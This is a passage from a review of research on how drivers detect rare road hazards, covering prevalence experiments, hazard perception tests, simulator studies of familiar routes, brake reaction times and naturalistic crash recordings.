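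Song and Wolfe later reanalysed all five experiments and found that some of the effect remained without feedback. They used ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), to estimate the rating at which viewers were as likely to call a clip a hazard as not. With full feedback, this threshold was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare. Without feedback, it was 0.13 higher, which was still statistically significant. Feedback therefore seems to enlarge the effect but may not be necessary for it. Song and Wolfe found no sign of prevalence-induced concept change.

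### Whether obvious danger protects people

The main purpose of the reanalysis was to find out whether people also miss very dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Such a study counts both a paper bag in the road and a charging moose as hazards, and an effect limited to minor hazards like the bag would hardly matter. Song and Wolfe sorted the hazard clips into quarters by danger rating and calculated how much rarity raised the miss rate in each. The increases below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

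| Experiment | Least dangerous quarter | Second | Third | Most dangerous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 32* | 20* | 21* | 12* |
| Answers could be changed | 37* | 26* | 18* | 6 |
| Feedback on misses only | 25* | 9 | 16* | 4 |
| No feedback | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1% compared with 10% | 20 | 16 | 36* | 12 |

(Song and Wolfe's text describes all four results for feedback on misses only as non-significant, but two of the p-values they list are below the threshold.)

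Only one of the five experiments showed a significant increase in misses for the most dangerous hazards, and it had 16 viewers. However, all five results point the same way, which strengthens the case for an effect. Viewers also missed fewer of these hazards than less dangerous ones in every condition, which left less room for an increase. In the full-feedback experiment, the miss rate for the most dangerous hazards at least doubled. The title *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* claims more than the data support. Obvious danger makes the effect smaller, but these experiments are too small to show whether it removes the effect when viewers can correct their answers or get no feedback.

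The second row of the table also suggests that slips matter most for obvious hazards. When viewers could change their answers, rarity raised misses by 37 points in the least dangerous quarter but only 6 in the most dangerous. Viewers usually notice at once if they press the wrong key for something as obvious as a moose, so they can correct it, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal may not have time to.

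### Searching while driving

In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) asked people in a driving simulator to report every motorcycle and bus they saw. Unlike viewers of dashcam clips, these participants had to steer while they watched for vehicles. Half of them met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Both groups detected the common type of vehicle faster than the rare one. Because each vehicle was common for one group and rare for the other, the size of a bus or the narrowness of a motorcycle can't explain the difference.

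The task in this experiment is more like driving, but its targets are less like hazards. A bus in its own lane needs no response, and the researchers had asked the drivers to look for it. The result does show that it matters how often a particular type of object appears, not just how often there is something to report. That fits motorcyclists' common complaint that drivers pull out in front of them because they are looking for cars.

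Becker's laboratory has studied how this kind of selectivity might arise. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a T or an O among similar letters, with both targets rare. The researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and showed people where it was. When all the extra targets were Ts, people found more of the rare Ts in the main task but no more of the Os. In an eye-tracking version, 80% of the extra targets were of one kind. People looked first at letters that resembled that kind, but did not examine more letters in total before giving up.

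So rarity can also affect where people look, which a criterion measured from button presses would not reveal. If the same is true on roads, practice at noticing one rare hazard will help little with another that looks different. However, letters on a plain background differ greatly from traffic, where drivers can spot a hazard by its movement as well as its appearance.

An obvious remedy for missing rare hazards is a machine that warns people. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested warning beeps with dashcam videos of one to five seconds. In their first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 46 young drivers reported whether it was on the left or the right. Beeps sped up their responses, even when the beep came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. When the beep came half a second before the hazard began, the average correct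 response came 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, about 400 milliseconds sooner than without a warning. Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points.

In the second experiment, half the videos had no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. The benefit disappeared. Another 48 drivers responded to hazards no faster with a warning than without one, whether the beeps were right 80% or 50% of the time. Song and Wolfe suggest that the drivers stopped relying on the beeps after too many false ones, since each heard at least 20 in a session. But the share of videos containing hazards also fell, from 100% to 50%, so the study can't fully separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of rarer hazards.

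False alarms are hard to avoid when hazards are rare. If 1% of moments contain a hazard, and a device detects 90% of hazards but gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless moments, only about 15% of its warnings will be real. Warnings can still be useful. The same paper cites analyses of police-reported collisions which found that cars with forward collision warnings crashed less often. Those systems warn only when a collision is imminent, which reduces false alarms but gives the driver less time to respond.

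### Hazard perception tests

A much older and larger body of research than the one covered so far shows that people get better at noticing hazards with experience. *Hazard perception* tests show filmed or computer-generated road scenes from the driver's seat and record how early a person responds to a developing hazard, such as a car edging out of a side road. Learner drivers in the UK have had to pass one since November 2002.

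Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, showed 16 clips from the official British test to 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years and 73 learners, nearly all with under 20 hours on the road. Each of the 18 hazards had a scoring window that opened when a skilled driver could first predict the hazard and closed when it was obvious. Responses scored 100 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3.

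The two groups noticed nearly the same number of hazards. On average, 86% of experienced drivers and 84% of learners responded within the window. The experienced drivers' advantage was almost entirely that they responded sooner.

Age could explain part of this, since the experienced drivers were on average 42 and the learners 23. But crash records suggest that experience matters apart from age. *The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) cites a study that followed some 7,000 new drivers. Among the young ones, experience over the first three years affected accident risk about four times as much as age did.

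What experienced drivers do differently is less certain. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which experienced drivers anticipated 90% of hazards and novices 62%. Novices in such studies tend to look at the hazard itself, while experienced drivers look at the clues that come before it. Other researchers say that novices look in the right places but take longer to work out what they are seeing and what to do. In one comparison, learners looked at the clues to some hazards as often as more experienced drivers did but still missed the hazards.

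One of Helman's clips is directly relevant to the claim that experience adapts people to common conditions. It showed a scene with several unusual elements, and the learners outscored the experienced drivers by 44.6 to 31.8. Helman and colleagues speculate that the learners recognised the combination from their training materials. A single clip is weak evidence, and the only other clip on which the learners did better showed an everyday event. The experienced drivers did better on the remaining 16 hazards. A test made entirely of unusual scenes would be worth building to see whether learners do better again.

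A test that separates novices from experienced drivers does not necessarily predict crashes. Grayson and Sexton describe four tests that Britain's National Foundation for Educational Research developed before the official one. All were statistically reliable, and three distinguished experienced drivers from inexperienced ones, but later studies found no link between scores and accidents. The items that worked best required good scanning and anticipation, and the designers of the official test built on these. Helman and colleagues cite large studies that link drivers' scores on the official British test, and on a similar one in New South Wales, to their collisions. The review *Hazard Perception in Driving* reports an estimate that the British test cut new drivers' crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3% in the following year. That reduction reflects both the practice people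 do to pass and the screening out of weak candidates.

### How experience and rarity combine

A hazard perception test compares different people when hazards are frequent. Every clip that Helman and colleagues used contained at least one hazard, and the people taking the test knew to look for them. A prevalence experiment instead compares how the same people perform when hazards are frequent and when they are rare.

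Experienced drivers could therefore miss fewer hazards than novices at every level of rarity, even if all drivers miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. Suppose that experience raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.5, and that every driver uses the criterion that minimizes the total number of misses and false alarms. When half of all scenes contain a hazard, the novice misses 23% of hazards and the experienced driver misses 11%. When only 4% of scenes contain one, the novice misses 91% and the experienced driver misses 51%. The experienced driver thus misses a larger share of rare hazards than the novice does of common ones.

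Experience might also work against drivers if many uneventful trips persuade them that hazards are very unlikely. Their criterion would then rise along with their sensitivity. The dashcam experiments don't show whether this happens because Kosovicheva and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not compare drivers with different amounts of experience. In other fields, expertise gives no clear protection. The mammogram readers had 5 to 30 years of experience, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals, too, failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare.

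The low-prevalence effect is hard to use as evidence about years of routine driving, though, because it appears within a half-hour session. The same viewers missed 40% of hazards in a session where hazards were rare and 18% in one where they were more common, whichever session came first, and the two were usually within a week of each other. The viewers were responding to recent odds, regardless of their driving habits. If drivers do the same, their criterion should fall again once hazards become more common, and long experience of quiet roads need not do lasting damage.

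People may take a while to adjust when hazards become more or less common. In the comparison of 10% and 1% prevalence, the criterion differed by 0.63 between sessions for people who did the 10% session first, but by only 0.26 for those who began with 1%. The second group may have stayed cautious about saying "hazard" after hazards became more common. The skin-lesion experiment showed this carry-over more directly, because people who had just judged a block with few diseased images, with feedback, were less willing to call an image diseased in the next block. For a driver, the risky time may be the first few minutes after leaving an empty motorway for a busy street.

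### From glimpses to driving

Kosovicheva and colleagues used clips lasting only a third of a second because longer ones would have shown the filming driver's reaction, and they cite earlier work in which adding footage from before the hazard made little difference. But drivers normally see a situation build up. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, showed 24 drivers 360-millisecond excerpts from different moments in 174 videos and asked them to click on the likeliest hazard. The drivers' predictions improved most between two seconds and half a second before the first visible sign of a collision. A clip taken just before the filming driver reacts therefore leaves out much of the period in which experienced drivers seem to gain their advantage.

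Drivers also get more than one look at a hazard. If a driver took three glimpses in a second, each with an independent 40% chance of missing the hazard, the chance of missing it in all three would be only about 6%. The true figure must be higher, because a person who has dismissed a shape once may well dismiss it again. Each missed glimpse also delays the driver's response by a third of a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels about nine metres.

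Researchers have since used longer clips and tracked viewers' eyes. In *Where and when do drivers look when searching for road hazards?*, 30 drivers watched dashcam footage and reported where the hazard was. When they were right, they had started looking towards the hazard's future position two seconds before the hazard began. They often found hazards without looking directly at them. In 40% of the trials they got wrong, they had looked directly at the hazard.

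That last figure varies a good deal between studies. *Did you look at the moose?* (Song and Wolfe, 2024), an earlier experiment with only eight drivers, found such errors relatively rare and concluded that people mostly looked too late or not at all. In *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* (Wee, Song and Wolfe, 2026), 20 drivers were given a second visual task away from the road, and they had never looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed. A system that tells drivers to look at the road may help those who were looking elsewhere, but not those who looked at the hazard and dismissed it.

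None of these eye-tracking experiments compared rare hazards with common ones, so they don't show which kind of error rarity increases. The closest test with continuous viewing, Paavola and Moore's (2025) *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, used grey discs instead of road scenes. People watched up to 20 discs fade in and out and reported any that stayed faint for too long. They did worse when these events were less likely, even though "rare" meant a probability of 25%. The low-prevalence effect therefore doesn't depend on dividing a task into separate trials. A secondary task meant to keep people alert narrowed the gap, but only because they missed more of the common events.

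Real hazards are also far rarer than those in any of these experiments. At 1% prevalence, a viewer sees about ten hazards an hour, while most drivers go an ordinary hour without a collision or near-collision. Misses rose as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, which suggests they would keep rising, but extending that trend to rates hundreds of times lower is guesswork.

The far more serious consequences of a miss make drivers less likely to overlook rare hazards, but how much less is unclear. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a larger reward for finding the rare target reduced the low-prevalence effect, but that prevalence influenced what people found more strongly than reward did when the two conflicted. The radiologists who missed 30% of cancers did so even though they believed that real patients depended on them. Drivers have a more immediate stake than either group, and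 can ease off the accelerator when in doubt. A test that offers only a choice between two keys doesn't allow this kind of partial response, so it probably overstates how often a cautious driver would do nothing.

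## Simulator and test-track studies of familiar roads and sudden events

In a driving simulator or on a test track, people can brake, steer or ease off the accelerator instead of pressing a key. Researchers can also create a routine by having people drive the same road repeatedly, and then change something on it.

### Repeated drives and altered signs

Martens and Fox (2007), in *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, recorded drivers' eye movements as they repeatedly drove the same route in a low-cost simulator. Martens, in *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving*, gives the schedule as 24 drives, five a day. Drivers had priority at one intersection until the last drive, when a different sign and new road markings required them to give way.

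By then the drivers were spending less time looking at the signs along the route, although they remembered them better. They looked at the new sign, but only two of the 12 responded to it, both after crossing the markings. With so few drivers, the true share who would respond could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and even 48% would be poor.

It is less clear that these drivers were inattentive. In the master's thesis *Route Familiarity Breeds Inattention and Cell-Phone Adds to it*, Yanko (2009) notes that a sign in a fixed position almost never changes, and that the old and new signs looked alike. A driver could watch the road carefully and still mistake the new sign for the old one. Yanko also reports that drivers who did not know the route were much more likely to give way. Familiarity therefore played a part, but it may have made drivers confident about what that one sign would be without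 making them less alert in general.

Martens describes another experiment, in a more advanced simulator, in which a road that people had been using became a no-entry road after 19 drives. Some drivers had followed an identical route every time, while others had seen partly varied surroundings. The two groups responded equally badly. Drivers on their very first drive also failed to expect a no-entry road and entered it. Martens concludes that the look of the road, rather than the 19 drives, had led people to expect that they could enter it. An extra yellow sign reduced errors, but only an audible message inside the car stopped everyone.

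This result is evidence against the idea that people must drive a particular road repeatedly before they stop responding to changes on it. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim about routine driving, because all of Martens's drivers were experienced, and years on other roads could have taught them that a road that looks open is open. Martens would have had to test learners as well to find out whether this had happened.

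The shorter glances, at least, also occur on real roads. Martens and Fox also had 28 people either drive an 18-kilometre rural route or watch it on video, 12 times over three days. The time they spent looking at objects along the route fell from day to day in both groups.

### Three months on one simulated road

Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, created a longer routine by paying 29 people to drive a simulated 24-kilometre stretch of New Zealand highway in 20 sessions over three months. Of these, 24 finished. When drivers noticed anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, they sounded the horn and said what it was. They also reported every Volkswagen Beetle, one of which approached on each half of the road. A comparison group of 30 newcomers drove in a single session.

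By the fifth or sixth session, drivers were saying unprompted that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". Charlton and Starkey altered the road in sessions 3, 12 and 19 without telling the drivers. The table shows the share of regular drivers who reported each change.

| Change to the road | Session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warning sign (a different one each time) | 41% | 35% | 21% |
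| Centreline missing for 160 metres | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge line missing for 160 metres | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Three white dots across the lane | 21% | 23% | 29% |
| Police car added | 62% | 69% | 63% |

Drivers became less likely to report warning signs and more likely to report missing lines. They also noticed the missing centreline sooner, an average of 20 metres before the gap in session 19, compared with 7 metres in session 3. Hardly anyone noticed changes beside the road. Nobody reported that a large farm silo had vanished, and only two people reported that a direction sign had changed from English to German.

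The decline in reports of warning signs is hard to interpret by itself because the sign changed each time, from a horse and rider to children to a pedestrian. The comparison with newcomers is better evidence. In session 19, five of the 24 regular drivers reported the pedestrian sign, whereas 19 of the 30 newcomers did. But some regular drivers may have seen the sign without mentioning it, since they reported fewer things in general as the weeks went by.

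The improvement for missing lines also needs caution, because the lines disappeared in all three sessions and drivers may partly have learned to watch for that change. But they also improved at spotting Beetles, noticing them at an average of 44 metres around session 5 and at 140 to 200 metres by session 10. Several said that in their own cars they had started flashing their headlights at Beetles, or reaching for the headlight control, which had sounded the horn in the simulator.

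Charlton and Starkey explain both trends with their tandem model. A conscious process controls driving at first, but with practice an unconscious process takes over, comparing the scene with stored memories of earlier drives. It becomes tuned to whatever helps the driver steer, or whatever the driver has practised looking for, and ignores the rest. In an earlier 12-week experiment, reported in *Driving without awareness* (2011), they had found that practice also made speed and lane position steadier.

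If the model is right, routine makes drivers quicker to notice some unusual events and slower to notice others. A stretch of road with no centreline is rare, but drivers notice it at once because it interferes with steering. A warning sign is easy to ignore because drivers don't need it to control the car.

Charlton and Starkey also had the drivers use a version of the road with the same bends but different trees and no landmarks. Their difficulty ratings rose to at least the level of the first session. The driving had therefore come to feel easy because they recognised the scenery, not because they knew the bends. This suggests that drivers shift from habit to conscious attention without prompting when their surroundings are obviously new. They may not do so when a new hazard, such as the tractor at the farm gate, appears in familiar surroundings.

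### Emergencies on a familiar route

Unlike those changes, the events in Yanko's experiment called for an emergency response. Forty-eight students each drove a 12-kilometre simulated route four times, half on route A and half on route B, and then everyone drove route A. The two groups therefore had the same amount of practice in the simulator and differed only in whether they knew the road. On this final drive they met seven emergencies, including a dog running out, a child running out from behind a parked car, and an oncoming car in their lane. Half of each group also held a hands-free phone conversation.

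Students who knew the route took an average of 1.73 seconds to brake when they were not on the phone and 1.90 seconds when they were. The other students took 1.64 and 1.74 seconds. Averaged over both conditions, knowing the route delayed braking by about an eighth of a second, nearly as much as the phone conversation did. At 95 km/h, the speed limit at most of the emergencies, a car travels about 3.3 metres in that time. The effect was only just statistically significant, but the students had had well under an hour to become familiar with the route.

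Yanko and Spalek, in *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), looked for the cause in three further experiments. Drivers followed a car that braked at random places, and pressed a button when they noticed a pedestrian heading for the road. Those who knew the route followed the car more closely and noticed pedestrians later. The zero-risk and threat-avoidance theories predict closer following, but it did not fully explain the slower reactions. When Yanko and Spalek held following distance constant, drivers who knew the route still reacted more slowly, both to the car ahead and to events at the side of the road.

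In their last experiment, Yanko and Spalek made the drivers concentrate on driving, and all the differences disappeared. They take this as a sign that people's minds wander on roads they know. The result also makes it unlikely that the drivers had lost a skill or had never learned it, because concentrating should not then have restored their performance so easily.

Familiarity with a road and driving experience can have opposite effects. In two simulator experiments, truck drivers met an unexpected rear-end emergency on a slippery road. Novices collided more often than experienced drivers, mainly because they took longer to start steering. Spending far more time in ordinary traffic had not left the experienced drivers worse prepared than the novices.

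### How long surprised drivers take to brake

Road engineers and crash investigators have long wanted to know how quickly a surprised driver brakes. In an early attempt to measure this, Johansson and Rumar (*Driver's brake-reaction times*, 1965) stopped 321 drivers on an open highway and told them that they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. Because these drivers expected the signal, they reacted faster than surprised drivers would. Johansson and Rumar therefore tested five people repeatedly, both when they expected a signal and when they did not, and multiplied the large group's times by the ratio of unexpected to expected times.

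*Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) gives this correction as 1.35 seconds, but the figure is a ratio. The corrected median was 0.9 seconds, which implies an original median of about 0.67 seconds, and Johansson and Rumar estimated that a quarter of drivers would need more than 1.2 seconds. The correction is weak because it comes from only five people. The signal was also a sound with a single meaning, so nobody had to work out what was happening or choose between braking and steering.

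In *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, Fambro and colleagues report four studies of braking in a more realistic emergency. When an unexpected object appeared, on a closed course or an open road, drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to brake, and 95% braked within 2.0 seconds. American highway designers allow 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 78 metres before it begins to slow.

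Green reviewed many such experiments in 2000 and concluded that expectation mattered most. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) summarise Green's estimates in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, and the table converts those estimates into distances.

| What the driver expects | Time to brake | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The event is fully expected | 0.70 to 0.75 s | 22 to 23 m |
| The event is common but unexpected, such as brake lights ahead | 1.25 s | 39 m |
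| The event is a surprise, such as an object moving into the car's path | About 1.5 s | 47 m |

By these figures, surprise adds at least 23 metres, or about five car lengths, to a driver's stopping distance. If two cars travelling side by side at 70 mph both brake at 7 m/s², but one driver starts braking 0.75 seconds later, that driver is still doing about 40 mph on reaching the point where the other stopped.

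### Summala's objection

Summala, who helped originate the zero-risk theory, replied that Green had averaged over situations of very different urgency. A driver who has plenty of room may respond slowly because there is no hurry. Summala wrote that drivers who had no warning braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average when an obstacle was about four seconds away. According to Markkula and colleagues, he argued that response time can fall to a second or less if the situation is urgent enough.

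An invented example shows how much urgency can matter. Two drivers are travelling at 70 mph, one of them a second behind the car in front (31 metres) and the other 2.5 seconds behind (78 metres). In each case the car in front brakes at 5 m/s². After t seconds the closing speed is 5t, and a gap that was D metres has shrunk to D − 2.5t². The time left before a collision, at the current closing speed, is therefore

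(D − 2.5t²) / 5t

Suppose that both drivers brake when this falls to five seconds. The closer driver then brakes 1.1 seconds after the brake lights come on, and the farther driver after 2.5 seconds. A researcher timing them from the brake lights would conclude that the farther driver reacted less than half as quickly, although both followed the same rule.

Later evidence favours Summala. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of experiments in which a car ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across the experiments, and the time gap when the car ahead began to brake accounted for 88% of that variation. Researchers have found a similar dependence on urgency in simulated takeovers from automation and in recordings of real crashes. However, the 88% refers to differences between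 the experiments' averages, so expectation could still make a large difference to how quickly drivers respond within each experiment.

Coley and colleagues provide a useful comparison between urgency and unfamiliarity. They put together results from several trials in the same simulator at TRL, a British transport research laboratory:

| Event | Average time to brake |
|---|---|
| Car or pedestrian emerging into the driver's path | 0.85 s |
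| Car ahead braking | 1.30 s |
| Motorway gantry collapsing | 1.53 s |
| Stationary vehicle a long way ahead | 3.52 s |

Hardly any drivers can have seen a gantry (the frame that holds signs above a motorway) fall down. Yet on average people braked for it only about a quarter of a second later than for a car slowing in front of them. They were by far the slowest to respond to a stationary vehicle, which is a familiar sight but did not at first look like a hazard at that distance. The trials were separate and used different procedures, and drivers in the first one faced a series of hazards that they may have come to expect, so small differences between the rows mean little.

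A driver who brakes quickly also may not have chosen the best response. Coley and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers have no ready-made response to a falling gantry. Drivers who steered began after 1.54 seconds on average, but steering times varied more than braking times. The middle 70% of steering responses ranged from 1.08 to 2.15 seconds, compared with 1.18 to 1.84 seconds for braking.

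### Why only the first emergency is a surprise

A surprise event is an emergency that a driver in an experiment has not been led to expect. Researchers can measure the effect of surprise while keeping urgency the same by putting the same person through the same emergency more than once. Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström (2010), in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking*, had 40 people follow a car in a simulator. The lead car braked hard six times, with some false alarms in between. Drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator 374 milliseconds sooner on the second occasion than on the first, and a car at 70 mph travels 12 metres in that time. Most of the improvement came at this step. Drivers took just as long as before to move their foot to the brake, so surprise had delayed the start of the response but not this movement.

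That is about half the gap between Green's figures for expected and surprising events. Expectation may not explain all of it, since drivers also learned from the first emergency what would happen and how to respond.

Repeating an event can change what drivers respond to as well as how fast they respond. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (Ljung Aust, Engström and Viström, 2013) compared drivers with and without a forward collision warning. The first time the car ahead braked, drivers with the warning responded no faster than those without it. When the event was repeated, the warning helped them a great deal. They now braked at the warning itself instead of waiting to see what the car ahead was doing, and their response times no longer depended strongly on how close that car was. In this they resembled the drivers Johansson and Rumar stopped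 on the highway, who were waiting for a sound.

Averaging over all the events would have made the warning appear to work in a surprise. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation Process for Active Safety Functions* (2012), Ljung Aust notes that tests of collision warnings often use such averages. He doubts that varying the timing or mixing in false alarms is enough to stop people from becoming readier to respond as a test goes on. The averages also hide most of the delay that surprise causes. If a driver is 374 milliseconds slower in the first of six emergencies and equally fast in the other five, the average rises by only about 62 milliseconds.

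Yanko's seven emergencies have the same weakness, because at most the first was a real surprise. Yanko acknowledges that the students knew they might have to respond to something at any time.

Giving each person only one emergency solves the problem, but it makes experiments expensive and yields little data. Suppose that 5% of drivers would fail completely in some emergency, for instance by never braking. An experiment with 30 people would have a 21% chance of including none of them. Small experiments can therefore measure how much surprise slows a typical driver, but they can easily miss the few who do nothing, and those drivers may account for many of the crashes.

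### What simulators leave out

People sometimes drive differently in a simulator because they can't get hurt. Coley and colleagues describe a simulator without motion in which some drivers who drifted over the edge of the lane corrected with large, rapid turns of the wheel. In a real car, these turns would have made the tyres squeal and might have caused a loss of control. The type of simulator can also affect how people respond. *Effects of forward collision warning, initial time headway and repeated scenario exposure*, by Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues, compared a fixed simulator with one that moves. Drivers without a collision warning improved with repetition in both, but their response times depended on the gap to the car ahead only in the moving one. The comparison is tentative because only six of these drivers in the fixed simulator had complete data.

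The routines in simulator studies are also short. The 20 sessions in Charlton and Starkey's study added up to 480 kilometres over three months. The study's regular drivers averaged 139 kilometres a week in their own cars, so the sessions equalled about three and a half weeks of their ordinary driving.

Researchers find it hardest to reproduce a driver who does not suspect a test. In one method they once used on public roads, a car pulled in front of a motorist and showed its brake lights without slowing, while researchers in a second car behind timed the response. They have stopped doing this because it was dangerous and the motorists had not consented. It also simulated an emergency poorly, because the car in front was not getting closer. Other experimenters used volunteers but did not tell them what was coming. Lerner rolled a large barrel in front of drivers in 1993, and they took 1.5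 seconds on average to brake.

Volunteers in a simulator know that somebody is studying their driving. Ljung Aust points out that drivers who suspect trouble slow down, leave a longer gap and pay more attention. In Yanko and Spalek's last experiment, the effect of familiarity disappeared when drivers concentrated on the road, so simulators may underestimate how much a familiar road slows drivers' reactions. A stronger test would give drivers months of uneventful sessions and then a single emergency, and compare them with people who faced the same emergency in their second session.

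## Recordings of real crashes and near-crashes

A *naturalistic driving study* records ordinary drivers in instrumented cars over months or years. The emergencies are unplanned, and the drivers, unlike volunteers in a simulator, have no reason to expect one on any particular trip.

The largest such study, SHRP 2 (the second Strategic Highway Research Program), recorded more than 3,000 drivers aged 16 to 80, each for up to a year, at six American sites. Engström and colleagues report that the recordings cover about 40 million miles and include about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes.

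According to Markkula and colleagues, software picked out possible events, for instance when a car's acceleration passed a set limit, and drivers could press a button to report an incident. Reviewers then watched the video of each candidate. They counted contact with an object at any speed as a crash if it measurably transferred or dissipated energy. In a *near-crash*, the driver avoided a collision by making a rapid manoeuvre that approached the limits of the vehicle. As a guideline, that meant braking at more than 0.5 g, or steering hard enough to produce a sideways acceleration above 0.4 g. A car braking at 0.5 g from 70 mph takes 6.4 seconds and 100 metres to stop.

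This definition of a crash is much broader than those used in national statistics. SHRP 2 recorded one crash every 20,000 miles, whereas the national estimate, including unreported crashes, is one per driver every 141,000 miles, so most of the recorded crashes must be minor bumps. SHRP 2 also recorded one near-crash every 5,700 miles. The average American licence holder drives about 13,700 miles a year, so a typical driver might have two near-crashes a year. Drivers evidently get some practice at emergency responses, but the practice is narrow, because in about half of the near-crashes the driver nearly ran into the vehicle ahead.

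### Braking as the car ahead looms

Markkula and colleagues analysed 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes of this rear-end kind. SHRP 2 supplied 46 of the crashes and 211 of the near-crashes, all involving cars. The others came from cameras in commercial fleets in the United States and four African countries, and some involved heavy trucks or buses.

To measure how urgent each situation was, the researchers tracked the width of the vehicle ahead in the video. From this they worked out θ, the angle the vehicle fills in the driver's view, and θ̇, the rate at which that angle grows. Their measure of looming is the ratio θ̇/θ. For a vehicle of width W at distance D, with the gap closing at speed v,

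θ ≈ W/D and θ̇ ≈ Wv/D², so θ̇/θ ≈ v/D

This is one divided by the time to collision. The width cancels out, so a driver can judge urgency from the growing image alone, without knowing the vehicle's size, distance or speed.

Suppose a driver is closing at 10 m/s (22 mph) on a car 50 metres ahead. Looming is 10/50, or 0.2 per second, so the car's image is growing by 20% a second and a collision is five seconds away. Two seconds later the gap is 30 metres and looming has risen to 0.33.

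A value of about 0.2 turned out to matter in the real emergencies. Markkula and colleagues could time braking against it in 264 events.

| Driver's view of the road | Events | Braked before looming reached 0.2 | Braked within a second of seeing it | Braked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked back when looming was already above 0.2 | 142 | – | 141 | 1 |
| Was watching as looming reached 0.2 | 122 | 20 | 80 | 22 |

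Drivers who looked back at the road when the car ahead was already looming braked after 0.42 seconds on average. The more urgent the situation, the sooner they braked and the faster they increased the braking.

Brake lights explain much less. In 59% of the events they were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in another 7% they never came on. When they came on during that look, drivers usually took more than a second to brake, and sometimes five or six seconds.

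These results cast doubt on the idea that surprise makes drivers slow. Green's 1.5 seconds for a surprise event starts at a moment the researcher chose, such as when the other car began to brake. If drivers respond to looming, they had little to respond to for much of that time, so the delay mainly reflects how quickly the situation became urgent. In four simulator studies of much the same emergency, average braking times ranged from one to three seconds, depending on speeds, gaps and how hard the car ahead braked. A model fitted to the real emergencies accounted for 73% of that variation.

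### Why a fast response can come too late

A driver who waits for looming may respond quickly and still crash. Take two cars travelling at 70 mph, both able to brake at 7 m/s². The car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind starts braking later by more than the time gap between the cars, they collide. Meanwhile, looming reaches 0.2 only when

(D − 3.5t²) / 7t = 5

where D is the original gap in metres and t is the time since the front car began to brake. Solving for t gives the time left to respond.

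| Gap between the cars | Looming reaches 0.2 after | Driver must brake within | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.83 s | 1.0 s | 0.17 s |
| 2 seconds | 1.55 s | 2.0 s | 0.45 s |
| 3 seconds | 2.20 s | 3.0 s | 0.80 s |

At a one-second gap, a driver who starts braking half a second after looming reaches 0.2 hits the other car at a closing speed of about 21 mph. She reacted quickly to the looming, but she had followed too closely or ignored the brake lights. Markkula and colleagues similarly argue that drivers can respond late because they failed to act on early cues and had only looming left to respond to. If uneventful driving leads people to leave shorter gaps, as the motivational theories propose, it could cause this crash without slowing anyone's reactions.

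Markkula and colleagues suggest that some drivers respond much later than others because the brain adds up noisy evidence for and against braking, and the driver responds when the total passes a threshold. Looming and brake lights are evidence for braking, while a turn signal on the car ahead is evidence against it, because it suggests that the car will soon be out of the way.

Some of the most delayed responses in the recordings fit this account well. In one, a slower vehicle signalled that it was leaving the motorway, then stayed in the lane and stopped. In another, a vehicle had stopped on a slip road while the driver behind was trying to merge. Both following drivers had the danger in front of them but good reason to expect something else. These cases best support the claim about routine driving, but Markkula and colleagues describe them as anecdotal and do not count them.

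### Looking away and misreading the road

Many drivers in these recordings had looked away from the road. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined glances before the SHRP 2 rear-end events. Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the vehicle ahead began to close, and looked back too late to avoid a collision. Most of the crashes involved glances shorter than two seconds. According to a National Academies summary, the earlier 100-car study also linked risk to a single badly timed glance.

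A short glance away from the road is usually harmless, and drivers mostly choose their moments well. They look away when they expect the car ahead to carry on as before, and occasionally they are wrong. Looking away and misjudging what will happen next therefore overlap as causes of crashes. A driver who has glanced at the radio thousands of times behind steadily moving traffic may come to think the gap is safe, but the recordings don't show whether she learned this from experience or never considered the risk.

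Phone use shows how much it matters where drivers look. The odds of a rear-end crash or near-crash were 5.6 times as high when drivers were texting as when they weren't. When they were talking on the phone, the odds were only about a tenth as high as when they weren't, and none of the crashes happened during a call. That estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.7), but lower odds are surprising because phone conversations slowed braking in Yanko's simulator. The National Academies suggest that a call keeps drivers from doing things that take their eyes off the road at the wrong moment. They caution that calls could still raise the risk of other kinds of crash, such as those caused by missing a red light.

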